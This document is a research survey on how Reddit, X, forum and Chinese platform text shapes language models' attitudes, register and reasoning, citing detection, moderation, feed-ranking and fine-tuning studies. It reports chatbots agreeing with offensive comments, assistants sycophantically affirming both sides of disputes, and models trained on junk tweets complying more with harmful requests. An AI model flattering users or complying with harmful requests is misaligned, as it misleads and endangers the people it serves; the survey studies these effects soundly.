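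By this strict standard, little of the text was machine-written. The highest monthly shares were 8.5 percent in r/teenagers, 7.7 percent in r/malefashionadvice and 6.3 percent in r/askscience, while r/politics never exceeded 1.3 percent. A small fraction of users often produced much of it. The strict threshold probably misses some machine text, but the detector can also mistake human text for machine text. Rates in r/teenagers were high throughout the period, which began eleven months before ChatGPT's release. La Cava and colleagues suggest that teenagers adopted the tools early, but people may have written some of the flagged comments themselves.

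False alarms matter a great deal when the true share is small. If a detector flags a fraction $f$ of all comments, catches a fraction $d$ of the machine-written ones and wrongly flags a fraction $r$ of the human ones, the true machine share is

$$s = \frac{f - r}{d - r}.$$

*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) reports that its detector wrongly flags 1.7 percent of human-written Reddit text. If a detector with that false-alarm rate caught every machine-written comment and flagged 3 percent of all comments, only 1.3 percent would actually be machine-written. Before ChatGPT's release, the study's detector flagged about 1.3 percent of Reddit text, which is below its false-alarm rate and therefore consistent with no machine text. The flagged share rose afterwards, but up to July 2024 it stayed lower on Reddit than on Medium, a blogging site, or Quora, a question-and-answer site.

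*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) gives a more recent estimate by comparing information-seeking subreddits with a control group of other subreddits. Machine-written comments fell by 5.7 percent in the information-seeking subreddits relative to the controls, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.7 to 11.2 percent. Among posts, the best estimate of the relative rise was smaller than a 5.1 percent share of AI-written posts would produce, though the uncertainty extended beyond that level. Because these figures are differences between the groups, they would not show an equal increase in both. In comments, the main detector could reliably detect only text from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The share of machine-written text across all of Reddit in 2026 is unknown and could be well above these estimates.

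Developers who remove everything a detector flags will also lose some human writing. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) tested an old OpenAI detector, designed for GPT-2's output, on 59,947 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9 percent of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5 percent of posts from Reddit in general. The difference is small, and some of the flagged posts may be machine-written, but removing human posts flagged by mistake would slightly change whose writing remains in a corpus.

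A vote threshold like Dolma's would probably let many machine-written comments through, because La Cava and colleagues found that such comments received about as much engagement as human ones, and sometimes more. The comments also had the warmth and readiness to show appreciation typical of AI assistants. Dolma's Reddit text ends in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, so it contains little of this writing. A model trained on newer Reddit posts may learn part of its manner from earlier assistants, and researchers could mistake that manner for the influence of Reddit's human users.

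## Community norms and the attitudes a model takes on

The attitudes in a platform's text depend on who writes there and on what the community tolerates and rewards. A community norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about what people may post. Norms affect training data because moderators delete some comments before a developer can collect them, and because users tailor their posts to what they know their community likes.

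### What moderators remove on Reddit

Reddit has a site-wide content policy. Each subreddit can add its own rules, and volunteer moderators, usually regular members, enforce them. About half of all subreddits had no written rules in the late 2010s, so Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet’s Hidden Rules*, inferred the norms from the comments moderators deleted. They recorded comments as users posted them between May 2016 and March 2017, then checked a day later which ones were gone. This produced 2.8 million removed comments from 100 large subreddits. They trained one classifier per subreddit to predict removals there, then ran every classifier on all the removed comments to estimate which other subreddits would also have deleted each one.

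They found norms at three levels:

- Eight norms applied almost everywhere, meaning that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers predicted removal. They forbid personal attacks, racist and homophobic abuse and attacks on moderators, among other things.
- Another 21 applied in groups of subreddits. A group that includes r/science and r/AskHistorians removes jokes and personal reactions, for example, and another removes comments that only say thanks.
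- The last 15 applied in single subreddits. Moderators of r/askscience delete diet advice and theories that people half remember from high school.

The classifiers were only moderately accurate, and annotators could not identify a norm behind 32 of the 100 topics they examined, so the boundaries between these levels are approximate.

Racist slurs broke the norms almost everywhere, but hostility towards Muslims and immigrants did so only in r/videos, r/gifs and r/OldSchoolCool. A developer who relies on moderators to remove such hostility will get uneven results.

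When a moderator removes a comment, Reddit replaces its text with the word "removed", but an archive that had already copied the comment keeps the original. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimates that moderators removed one in twenty of the comments that broke site-wide norms in 2016 and one in ten in 2020, so most of the hostile text stays in place. Norms may have a larger effect by changing what people decide to write than through removals. *Shaping Online Dialogue* (2023) found that users interacted more after subreddits restricted the content they allowed, so rules can also change how people converse.

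### Votes, feeds and older forums

Votes determine how prominently Reddit displays a comment. The vote count is not part of the comment's text, so it is not in the text a model trains on unless the developer adds it. Votes still affect the corpus, because comments near the top of a thread probably attract more replies and because developers often select by score, as Soldaini and colleagues did for Dolma.

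Most posts on X are short and public, and strangers can reply to them. Users can also repost others' posts to their own followers, or quote them and add a comment. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* reports that X receives about 400 million new posts a day, of which a user reads a few hundred. The ranked feed selects these largely by predicting which posts the user will like, repost or reply to.

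In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured how Twitter's feed ranking affects what users see. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feeds of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order and judged the writers of the ranked tweets to be angrier by 0.47 standard deviations, a moderate difference. Partisanship and hostility towards the reader's political opponents were each 0.24 standard deviations higher in the ranked tweets. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations.

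Users liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, so the ranking did not simply reflect their preferences. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, which makes the exact effect sizes uncertain.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American X users in autumn 2024 for *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to express those people's own stated values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the posts the feed promoted tended slightly the other way (−0.15). Replies may explain part of this pattern. The researchers note that X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, and they found that people's replies matched their values less well than their likes and reposts did. One possible reason is that people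 often reply to object, though the study did not test this causally.

A model trained on conversation from X learns turn-taking from the replies. If users reply most to posts that provoke them, a corpus of reply chains will contain more confrontation than a random sample of posts, even if the developer ignores the feed. Over several years, people might also write angrier posts because of the feed, but Milli and colleagues observed only one short period, so they could not measure this.

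Reposts and quote posts cause simpler problems. Reposts are exact copies, which a developer can remove by deduplication. A quote post loses its meaning if the developer stores only the added comment. For example, a model cannot learn from "Absolutely shameful" alone what the comment condemns.

Older forums mostly show messages in chronological order, without votes or personalised ranking. Regular members and moderators keep threads on topic, so a forum about sailing or Islam mainly contains the opinions of people who care about the subject. Forums differ widely in what they accept. Chandrasekharan and colleagues mention that users of 4chan and Something Awful may celebrate behaviour that other communities consider harmful.

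### Agreement with offensive comments

Early chatbots reproduced Reddit users' tendency to agree with offensive comments. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) took 2,000 Reddit threads from 2019, deliberately including many offensive ones, and had DialoGPT and GPT-3 add replies. Crowd workers labelled which comments were offensive and whether each reply agreed with the comments before it.

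Reddit users expressed agreement in 42 percent of their replies to offensive comments and 13 percent of their replies to safe ones. An automated analysis of 5 million threads also found a threefold difference. The tendency was weaker in both models, which were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

Baheti and colleagues suggest that people who dislike an offensive comment tend to ignore it. If so, a model could learn an attitude that few users hold. Suppose 100 people read an offensive comment and 10 agree with it. If 4 of those 10 reply but only 6 of the other 90 do, 40 percent of the replies will agree. A model trained on the thread would learn that rate, rather than the 10 percent rate among readers, because silent readers leave no text.

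DialoGPT's developers filtered out threads that contained offensive phrases. This reduced the model's profanity but did not remove its tendency to agree. Only 3 percent of the model's offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 66 percent of the offensive replies by Reddit users.

BlenderBot had extra training on polite conversations. In a human evaluation on 250 offensive threads, 14 percent of its replies were offensive, compared with 26 percent of DialoGPT's, but it agreed more often (26 percent of replies, compared with 21 percent). Many of its replies opened with friendly phrases such as "I know right?" Further training on replies that were both safe and neutral reduced DialoGPT's rate of agreement from 21 to 17 percent and its rate of offensive replies from 26 to 18 percent.

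The evidence that Reddit shaped the model's attitudes is incomplete. Annotators often disagreed about stance, with an agreement score of 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The prompt framed the task as continuing a Reddit conversation, so GPT-3 may have been imitating Reddit on request. The experiment also had no comparison model trained on another platform's conversations.

All three chatbots are now historical, and research on newer assistants has concentrated on sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) cites a finding by Cheng and colleagues that models affirmed both sides of a personal dispute in nearly half of cases. The disputes came from Reddit, but the models did not necessarily learn sycophancy there. Post-training can also produce it if human reviewers prefer answers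 that agree with them.

### Sentiment in six online communities

Wald and Pfahler (2023), in *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, came closer to isolating the effect of training text. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the same base model, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, on each of six datasets. Four came from Reddit: r/WallStreetBets, several cryptocurrency subreddits, r/NoNewNormal (a since-banned subreddit that opposed pandemic restrictions) and comments from across the site that mentioned COVID-19. The other two came from religious forums, ChristianChat and the Muslim forum Ummah. Each copy trained on 1.5 to 2.8 million post-comment pairs.

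Each model then answered 266 prompts, 50 times each. A typical prompt was "What is your opinion on" followed by a term for one of 15 demographic groups. A program scored each answer's sentiment from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The table gives the average scores for three religious groups. The last column is the score for Christians minus the score for Muslims.

| Fine-tuning text | Christians | Jews | Muslims | Gap |
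|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-Neo) | 0.300 | 0.236 | 0.170 | 0.130 |
| ChristianChat | 0.316 | 0.225 | 0.080 | 0.236 |
| Ummah | 0.174 | 0.141 | 0.143 | 0.031 |
| r/NoNewNormal | 0.119 | −0.028 | −0.018 | 0.137 |
| COVID-19 comments | 0.012 | −0.015 | −0.013 | 0.025 |
| Cryptocurrency subreddits | 0.196 | 0.227 | 0.158 | 0.038 |
| r/WallStreetBets | −0.059 | 0.078 | −0.066 | 0.007 |

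Training on the Christian forum nearly doubled the gap between the scores for Christians and Muslims, while training on the Muslim forum removed most of it. Wald and Pfahler describe the r/NoNewNormal model as clearly biased in favour of Christianity, but its gap is almost the same as the original model's. The score for Jews changed more, from 0.064 below the score for Christians before fine-tuning to 0.147 below it afterwards.

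All seven models wrote more positively about rich people than about poor people. The gap was largest in the original model, at 0.42, and fine-tuning on any of the six communities reduced it. Some of the gap is an artefact, because the scoring program treats the word "poor" as negative and "rich" as positive.

The r/WallStreetBets model was by far the most toxic. Nearly all its answers contained abuse or talk of banning someone from Reddit. It probably learned to talk about bans from moderators' notices and from users calling for each other's removal, so a model can also pick up the language a community uses to enforce its norms.

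The copies started from the same model, so their training text is the most likely cause of the larger differences between them. Smaller differences could be chance, because the comparison uses only one fine-tuned model per community. The communities also discuss very different subjects, so the experiment cannot separate the influence of Reddit as a platform from the influence of talking about a disease, a religion or the stock market.

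### OpinionGPT and the World Values Survey

Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2023), in *OpinionGPT*, trained models on subreddits named after groups of people. On r/AskAGerman, for example, anyone may ask a question but only Germans are supposed to answer. The researchers chose 13 such subreddits to represent 11 groups defined by politics, region, age or gender. They paired questions with the most upvoted answers, left out texts longer than 75 words and collected up to 20,000 pairs per group. They then trained an adapter for each group on top of the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes a model's behaviour while the original parameters stay fixed.

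The adapters' answers were recognisably different. On stricter gun laws, the conservative adapter's answer was "No. I believe in more guns", while the liberal adapter's was a proposal for a national registry of guns and their owners. But the developers chose between versions of the model mostly by reading answers, and single answers are weak evidence. Their summary lists the answer for old people as "no", but the full answer they print begins with "Yes".

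The choice of data probably made the groups look more distinct than they are. The researchers used votes to select the answers each community liked best, and they dropped people who had commented in more than one related subreddit, such as both r/AskALiberal and r/AskConservatives. The prompt also named the subreddit, so some of the contrast may come from what Llama 2 had already learned about that name.

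*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, January 2026) gave the adapters a harder test. It compared adapters for ten groups, built on Microsoft's small Phi-3 model, with real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international study of social, political and religious attitudes. Each model answered 193 questions 500 times. For every group, the distribution of the adapter's answers was closer to the respondents' than the unmodified model's was. For eight of the ten groups, the adapter also improved the match more than instructing the model to answer as a member of the group did.

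The adapters were much worse at reproducing how opinions go together. Groups that place more importance on family, for instance, might also show more respect for authority. Williams and colleagues calculated how strongly answers to each pair of questions were correlated across the ten groups, for people and for the models, and compared the two patterns. A perfect match would score 1, and two random halves of the human respondents scored 0.999 against each other. The adapters scored 0.09, and the instructed model scored 0.16. With the questions combined into 12 broad topics, the adapters' score fell to about zero and the instructed model's rose to 0.24.

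An adapter can therefore learn roughly how a group answers separate questions without learning the outlook that connects the answers. Williams and colleagues suggest that separately trained adapters may diverge in unrelated ways. Their calculation uses group averages, so it does not show how opinions combine within one person.

The better match on single questions might also arise because fine-tuning on any informal text makes a model's answers more varied and therefore more like survey responses. The evidence of group attitudes would be stronger if the German adapter matched Germans' answers better than the other adapters did.

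### Moral verdicts from r/AmITheAsshole

On r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Commenters reply with a standard code, such as NTA ("not the asshole") or YTA ("you're the asshole"), and usually give their reasons. The codes serve as labels for millions of moral judgments. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) describes a collection of more than 7 million verdicts up to April 2020, as well as Scruples, a 2021 dataset with 32,000 dilemmas and 625,000 judgments. The Allen Institute for AI used Scruples in training Delphi, a 2021 model that gave moral verdicts on short descriptions of behaviour.

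The crowd's verdicts depend partly on who is asking. Earlier research cited in the same paper found that men and older people were more likely to receive negative judgments. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) draws on 126,716 comments by people of known age and gender, and links judgments to bias between groups. A model trained on these verdicts could learn which people tend to be blamed, as well as which behaviour.

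Assistants' moral judgements can differ from those of a platform's users. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, tested ten models on 1,618 dilemmas from the second half of 2024. For each dilemma, they asked each model for as many verdicts as commenters had given, then compared the shares of model and human verdicts that called the behaviour acceptable. The average difference was 0.25 for the best GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. The models matched commenters well when commenters largely agreed, but the GPT models' difference rose to 0.34 when commenters were almost evenly split. In those cases, even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

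Part of this gap comes from a lack of variety in the models' verdicts. If people split 50 to 50, a model that always gives the same verdict is off by 0.5, whichever verdict it gives. The models and commenters also gave different reasons. The ten most common values made up 82 percent of the values the models mentioned, but only 35 percent of those commenters mentioned. Autonomy alone accounted for 22 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of the commenters'. Telling a model to answer as a member of the subreddit, with a particular age and gender, did not bring its verdicts closer to the crowd's.

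The wording of the dilemmas may also have contributed. The commenters had judged the original posts, but Russo and colleagues had a language model rewrite them so that they no longer looked like Reddit posts. Experiments by van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that such rewriting can change a model's verdict. They gave 2,939 dilemmas from early 2025 to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5. Minor edits, such as removing a sentence, changed 7.5 percent of verdicts, about as many as one would expect from asking the same question again. Retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the subreddit's jargon, changed 24 percent.

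Changing the instructions had an even larger effect. In a sample with equal numbers of four verdicts, a model gave the same verdict under all three sets of instructions in only 36 percent of cases. A single test is therefore weak evidence of an assistant's moral attitudes. To find out whether the leniency comes from Reddit text or from post-training, researchers would need to compare each assistant with its own base model.

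### Whose attitudes a subreddit contains

The people who answer on r/AskAGerman are not a representative sample of Germans. Answering in English favours Germans who are comfortable in that language, and the readers who vote on their answers need not be German. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that their adapters model only the part of each group that posts on Reddit. Their women's adapter, meant to represent women in general, produced an answer to the question about guns from the perspective of an Australian. Williams and colleagues found weaker matches for Middle Easterners and old people, and suggest that the Reddit data may represent these groups poorly.

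The same people can write differently in different communities. *Moral tone of right-wing Redditors varies by context* (Dolan, 2025) reports on research by Michalis Mamakos, Tessa Charlesworth and Eli Finkel, who analysed Reddit comments from 2006 to 2022. Right-leaning users connected politics with morality more strongly in right-leaning subreddits than in mixed ones such as r/Parenting, while left-leaning users did so about equally in left-leaning and mixed subreddits. The researchers inferred users' politics from the subreddits they used, a method that is sometimes wrong.

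These problems seriously weaken any claim that an adapter shows what Germans, women or conservatives think. They matter much less for the claim that a model picks up attitudes from its training text, because that claim is about whoever wrote the text, regardless of the subreddit's name. They also make it harder to choose training data. A developer who drops r/Conservative but keeps r/Parenting may still include many of the same right-leaning writers, though mostly through their milder posts.

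## Register, length and reasoning

A model trained on a platform's conversations can learn how the platform's users write as well as what they think. It may learn how long and how formal a message should be, and whether to explain an answer or just give it. Linguists describe such habits by counting features of the text.

### Counting the features of a register

The linguist Douglas Biber developed the standard method in the 1980s by comparing how often grammatical features occur in speech and in different kinds of writing. *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026) lists the features, which include first- and second-person pronouns, questions that open with words such as "why", and nominalisations (nouns ending in -tion, -ment, -ness or -ity). *Neurobiber* (2025) describes software that finds such features automatically, along with contractions,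 average word length, hashtags and laughter abbreviations such as "lol".

For example, "I don't get it, why won't you just restart it?" has ten words, with one first-person pronoun, one second-person pronoun, two contractions and a question. "The installation of the replacement requires the completion of a registration" has eleven words, four nominalisations and no pronouns.

For longer texts, Biber combined features that tend to occur together into a single score, called a dimension. Let $r_f$ be the number of times feature $f$ occurs per 1,000 words, and let $\mu_f$ and $\sigma_f$ be the mean and standard deviation of that rate across all the texts in the comparison. Then

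$$z_f = \frac{r_f - \mu_f}{\sigma_f}, \qquad D = \sum_{f \in P} z_f - \sum_{f \in N} z_f .$$

Texts that use the features in $P$ often tend to use those in $N$ rarely. On Biber's best-known dimension, $P$ includes contractions and second-person pronouns, while $N$ includes nouns and long words, so a chatty comment scores high and a legal notice scores low.

Researchers have rarely counted the same features in English Reddit comments, tweets and forum answers, so the available figures allow only a rough comparison. Tweets are clearly the shortest. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used a collection of tweets from 2021 to 2023. Half had 30 tokens or fewer, and only 1.3 percent had more than 100. Dolma's Reddit documents are much longer, at about 190 words on average, but Dolma leaves out short comments.

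*Analysis of Named Entity Recognition and Linking for Tweets* (2014) finds that words in tweets are generally shorter than those in newswire, which average 5.1 characters. It also finds that slang abbreviations are about ten times as common in tweets, though they still make up fewer than one word in a thousand there.

Some of Twitter's style came from its length limit, which was 140 characters until late 2017 and then 280. *How Constraints Affect Content* (2018) compared tweets of 136 to 140 characters from before and after the change, matched by user or topic, and found systematic linguistic differences in those that people had shortened to fit the old limit. People also trimmed their writing to fit the new limit. *Adoption of Twitter's New Length Limit* (2020) found fewer conjunctions and numbers in tweets of exactly 280 characters. A model trained on tweets from 2015 therefore learns a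 somewhat different register from one trained on tweets from 2025.

In the closest comparison for forums, Coussé and Adesam (2025) counted features in Swedish blogs, tweets and two forums, Flashback and Familjeliv. The language in all four sources was informal and resembled speech, but to different degrees.

Register also varies widely within a platform. Xing and colleagues found that words such as "I" and "my" made up 1.2 percent of the words in short, popular tweets but 0.3 percent in long tweets that nobody had liked or shared. In *A multivariate register perspective on Reddit*, Frenken measured 42 features in texts from 33 subreddits and found that the subreddits formed overlapping clusters. Across English social media, topic, community and author seem to predict register better than the platform alone does. Changing which subreddits a corpus includes may therefore change its register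 as much as replacing Reddit with another site.

### Models trained on one register

Register affects what a model can do as well as how it writes. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, used a classifier to sort English web pages by register. They trained a separate 1.71-billion-parameter model on each register, for up to 100 billion tokens. The table gives each model's average accuracy on nine multiple-choice benchmarks, which mostly test science, general knowledge and common sense.

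| Training text | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Pages that both instruct and inform | 46.5 |
| Unfiltered sample of all registers | 45.7 |
| Descriptions of things and people | 45.2 |
| Opinion | 44.7 |
| Instructions | 44.7 |
| Narrative, including news and blogs | 44.1 |
| Informational pages | 43.7 |
| Forum discussion | 43.1 |
| Interviews and speeches | 42.2 |
| News only | 41.8 |
| Advertising | 39.3 |
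| Machine-translated pages | 37.4 |
| Lyrics and poems | 35.8 |

The model trained on forum discussion ranked seventh of the twelve trained on selected text, or fifth of nine counting only the main registers. It ranked above the model trained on news, which many developers would consider better training material.

Myntti and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of registers. An equal mixture of five kinds of text (instructions, descriptions, pages that both instruct and inform, opinion and narrative) scored 47.2 percent. Adding forum discussion as a sixth equal part lowered the score to 46.4 percent, which was still better than the unfiltered sample. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the forum discussion replaced some of the text from the other registers. It may have been harmful, or just less useful than that text.

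The drop also depends on how one averages the results. One of the nine benchmarks, MMLU, covers 57 subjects, and Myntti and colleagues counted it once so that it wouldn't dominate the average. If each subject counts separately, adding forum discussion raises the score from 32.0 to 32.5 percent. The drop is therefore weak evidence against forum text.

None of the benchmarks tests conversation. They are all multiple choice, so a model never has to write a reply, recognise that someone is upset or clarify a vague question. SIQA concerns social situations, but even the models that improved most on it gained only about 3 percentage points over training. Myntti and colleagues point out that their tests put a model trained on lyrics at a disadvantage because none measures poetic ability. The same objection applies to a model trained on forums. Their forum pages also came from across the web, so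 the result describes a register rather than any single platform.

### The "brain rot" experiment

Xing and colleagues tested whether further training on trivial tweets harms a model that can already reason. "Brain rot" is a popular term for the mental effects of consuming too much trivial online content. They used two definitions of junk:

- By engagement, junk meant tweets of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. The control text was tweets of more than 100 tokens with none.
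- By quality, GPT-4o-mini labelled tweets as junk if they contained, for example, clickbait, conspiracy theories or boasts about the writer's lifestyle. The control text was tweets it considered accurate, thoughtful or educational. Its labels agreed with those of three human annotators 76 percent of the time.

Each set contained about 1.22 million tokens; Dolma has about 73,000 times as much Reddit text. The researchers gave each of four post-trained models continual pretraining on the junk, the control text or one of three mixtures. They then fine-tuned all the models on 5,000 examples of instructions and answers, because the tweets had weakened their ability to follow instructions. The original models received the same fine-tuning.

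The next table shows the results for Llama 3 8B under the engagement definition. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and here the model was prompted to reason step by step. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text. The risk scores measure compliance with harmful requests, as judged by GPT-4o, so lower is better. The personality scores come from multiple-choice questions about how to act in everyday situations.

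| Test | Original model | 0% junk | 50% junk | 100% junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge with reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 57.2 |
| RULER, all tasks | 93.9 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 71.0 |
| RULER, finding common words | 91.8 | 83.7 | 61.8 | 52.3 |
| AdvBench risk | 61.4 | 68.0 | 89.0 | 88.8 |
| HH-RLHF risk | 57.2 | 63.4 | 68.0 | 70.8 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 29.4 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 24.0 | 47.0 |
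| Machiavellianism | 17.8 | 23.7 | 31.0 | 33.0 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 68.0 | 64.3 |

The decline in reasoning is large and steady. The score on ARC-Challenge falls from 72.1 to 57.2. The benchmark has 1,172 questions, so the choice of questions alone would move a score by only a point or two.

The personality scores are harder to interpret. The psychopathy score rose by 37.5 points in the control model, which had seen no junk, and by a further 36 points in the junk model. It was lower when half the training data was junk than when none was. The scores measure which questionnaire answers became more likely, but they don't establish that the model had acquired a personality.

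Junk defined by quality did less damage. The reasoning score was 67.7 with junk and 76.6 with control text, and replacing a fifth of the junk with control text removed the difference. The AdvBench risk score was almost the same for both, at about 84, well above the original 61.4. Earlier research had found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, so the rise in risk can't be attributed entirely to the junk.

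Llama 3 8B was also the most sensitive of the four models. The table below compares the control and junk versions of each model, again under the engagement definition, with the control score first in each cell.

| Model | ARC-Challenge with reasoning | RULER | AdvBench risk | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.1 → 57.2 | 89.7 → 71.0 | 68.0 → 88.8 | 39.7 → 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0 → 83.5 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 43.2 → 44.4 | 0.3 → 1.1 |
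| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38.1 → 31.4 | 67.8 → 47.6 | 71.2 → 88.0 | 4.4 → 12.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 → 86.4 | 94.1 → 93.3 | 39.0 → 46.4 | 0.8 → 2.1 |

Every score moved in the same direction, but psychopathy rose sharply only in Llama. In Qwen3 4B, the psychopathy score started at 21.5 and fell close to zero after training on either kind of tweet.

### Skipped reasoning

The junk models often answered without reasoning first. Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort Llama's wrong answers on ARC-Challenge by type of failure. After training on short, popular tweets, Llama got 501 questions wrong and gave no reasoning for 75 percent of them. In other cases it reasoned without a plan, or made a plan and skipped steps.

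A model trained on tweets that rarely contain an argument might learn to give short answers. To see whether length explained the whole effect, the researchers trained another copy of Llama on short tweets regardless of popularity. It got 402 questions wrong and gave no reasoning for 30 percent of them. Short text evidently contributes to the problem, but so does popularity.

They also compared very popular tweets with ignored ones, regardless of length. The model's reasoning score was 16.6 points lower after training on popular tweets than on ignored ones, and 10 points lower after training on short tweets than on long ones. Length made more difference to safety, with a gap of 28.6 points in AdvBench risk, compared with 6.4 points for popularity.

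It is unclear why popularity would impair reasoning. The short, popular tweets were angrier and more negative than the control tweets, but these differences may be unrelated to the result. Repetition is an unlikely cause, because the control set contained more duplicates (14.1 percent, compared with 5.1 percent in the junk set).

### Tweets compared with ordinary web pages

The main experiment used tweets for both the junk and the control text, so it compares kinds of tweet and cannot show whether Twitter is worse for a model than Reddit or a forum. The control tweets were also unusually long, since very few tweets exceed 100 tokens.

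Two additional versions of Llama 3 8B come closer to testing the effect of the platform itself. One was trained on randomly chosen tweets and the other on the same amount of text from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. The model trained on tweets scored 66.8 on reasoning and the one trained on web pages scored 66.6, both about 10 points below the original model. On this test, random tweets did no more harm than ordinary web text.

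Training on random tweets gave worse results than training on web pages in the other tests. RULER scores were 76.4 for tweets and 90.3 for web pages, and AdvBench risk, where lower is better, was 83.1 for tweets and 75.2 for web pages. Web pages are usually much longer than tweets, so practice with long documents could explain the RULER result. A comparison with comments of the same length from Reddit or a forum would help separate the effect of length from that of the platform, but the experiment did not include one. Xing and colleagues say their results should not be extended to all social media.

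### How lasting the damage was

More instruction tuning undid part of the harm. Xing and colleagues increased it from 5,000 to 50,000 examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. The best repaired version of Llama scored 9 points below the original model on RULER, a test of long-context ability, compared with about 23 points below before the repair. On ARC-Challenge with reasoning, the gap narrowed only from about 20 points to 17.3. AdvBench risk remained 17.4 points higher than the original model's, down from about 27 points higher. Further training on web pages or on the control tweets helped less than instruction tuning.

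The researchers also tried to repair the reasoning without more training. When Llama criticised and revised its own answers, it made even more mistakes. After six rounds of criticism from GPT-4o-mini, it skipped steps about as rarely as the original model. But GPT-4o-mini also pointed out errors of fact and logic, so the improvement does not prove that Llama's own reasoning ability was intact.

The damage depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes a model. At a tenth of the usual rate, the ARC-Challenge score without step-by-step reasoning was 46.3 with junk and 50.4 with control tweets. At ten times the usual rate, the scores fell to 25.2 and 37.0, so even the control tweets did severe harm.

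The experiment trained each model on the tweets three times after pretraining, with no other text mixed in. The results are therefore a better guide to the risk of updating a finished model on a feed of recent posts than to the risk of mixing a few tweets into trillions of tokens of pretraining text.

### Fine-tuning on Chinese platforms

Liang, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared platforms in *COIG-CQIA*, though at the fine-tuning stage. They collected instructions and answers from Chinese websites and fine-tuned two models separately on each source. GPT-4o scored the resulting models on about 200 tasks, including open questions, summaries, mathematics and programming. The table shows the average scores for the five social sources.

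| Source | Examples | Qwen2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 53.7 | 6.9 |
| Ruozhiba (forum for wordplay and logical traps) | 240 | 83.5 | 42.7 |
| Zhihu (questions and answers) | 8,837 | 63.7 | 26.5 |
| SegmentFault (programming questions) | 458 | 58.6 | 24.3 |
| Douban (books, films and television) | 3,132 | 47.0 | 22.2 |
| Xiaohongshu (posts about daily life) | 1,508 | 36.9 | 16.3 |

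The ranking was the same for both models. Ruozhiba also did best of the five on a safety benchmark. A third model scored 81.3 after training on Ruozhiba and between 75.8 and 78.0 after training on the others.

Ruozhiba's advantage may come largely from GPT-4, not from jokes and riddles teaching a model to reason, though Liang and colleagues suggest something close to this. The forum's users supplied only the questions. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and human reviewers made it try again until it got them right, while the other four sources kept answers or posts by users. GPT-4o may also have preferred answers in a style close to its own.

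The remaining four sources are easier to compare, but they differ in size and in the tasks the researchers built from them. Zhihu and SegmentFault already consist of questions and answers, much like the test, while Douban supplied plot summaries, reviews and recommendations. The form of the examples evidently mattered more than their number, since SegmentFault led to a higher score than Douban with about a seventh as many. Qwen2 scored only 30.2 when trained on 1,876 articles from the Chinese version of the instruction site wikiHow, lower than with any of the social platforms, so the platforms were not uniformly poor material.

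### Whether assistants still write like X or Reddit users

Post-training tends to reduce a model's ability to write like a platform's users. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) asked nine open-weight models to reply to real messages from X, Bluesky and the subreddit r/politics. Each prompt described the person whose reply the model was to imitate. They then trained a classifier to tell the models' replies from human ones. A classifier that guesses is right half the time, so lower accuracy means a better imitation.

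The classifier was right at least 85 percent of the time for every model on every platform. Base models from the Llama, Mistral and Apertus families were the hardest to detect, and their instruction-tuned versions were easier. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters was no more humanlike than the smaller models.

Replies in the style of X were consistently the hardest to detect. Pagan and colleagues suggest that X may have a more distinctive style or that the models' training data may contain more text from X. Another possible reason is that the models were told to answer in one sentence, which suits X better than r/politics. The number of words in a reply was one of the main clues on Reddit and Bluesky, while on X many replies could be detected by their hashtags and emojis. The samples also differed, since the Reddit text was all political and each Bluesky "user" was a cluster of similar accounts.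 The ranking of the platforms is therefore weak evidence about what the models had trained on.

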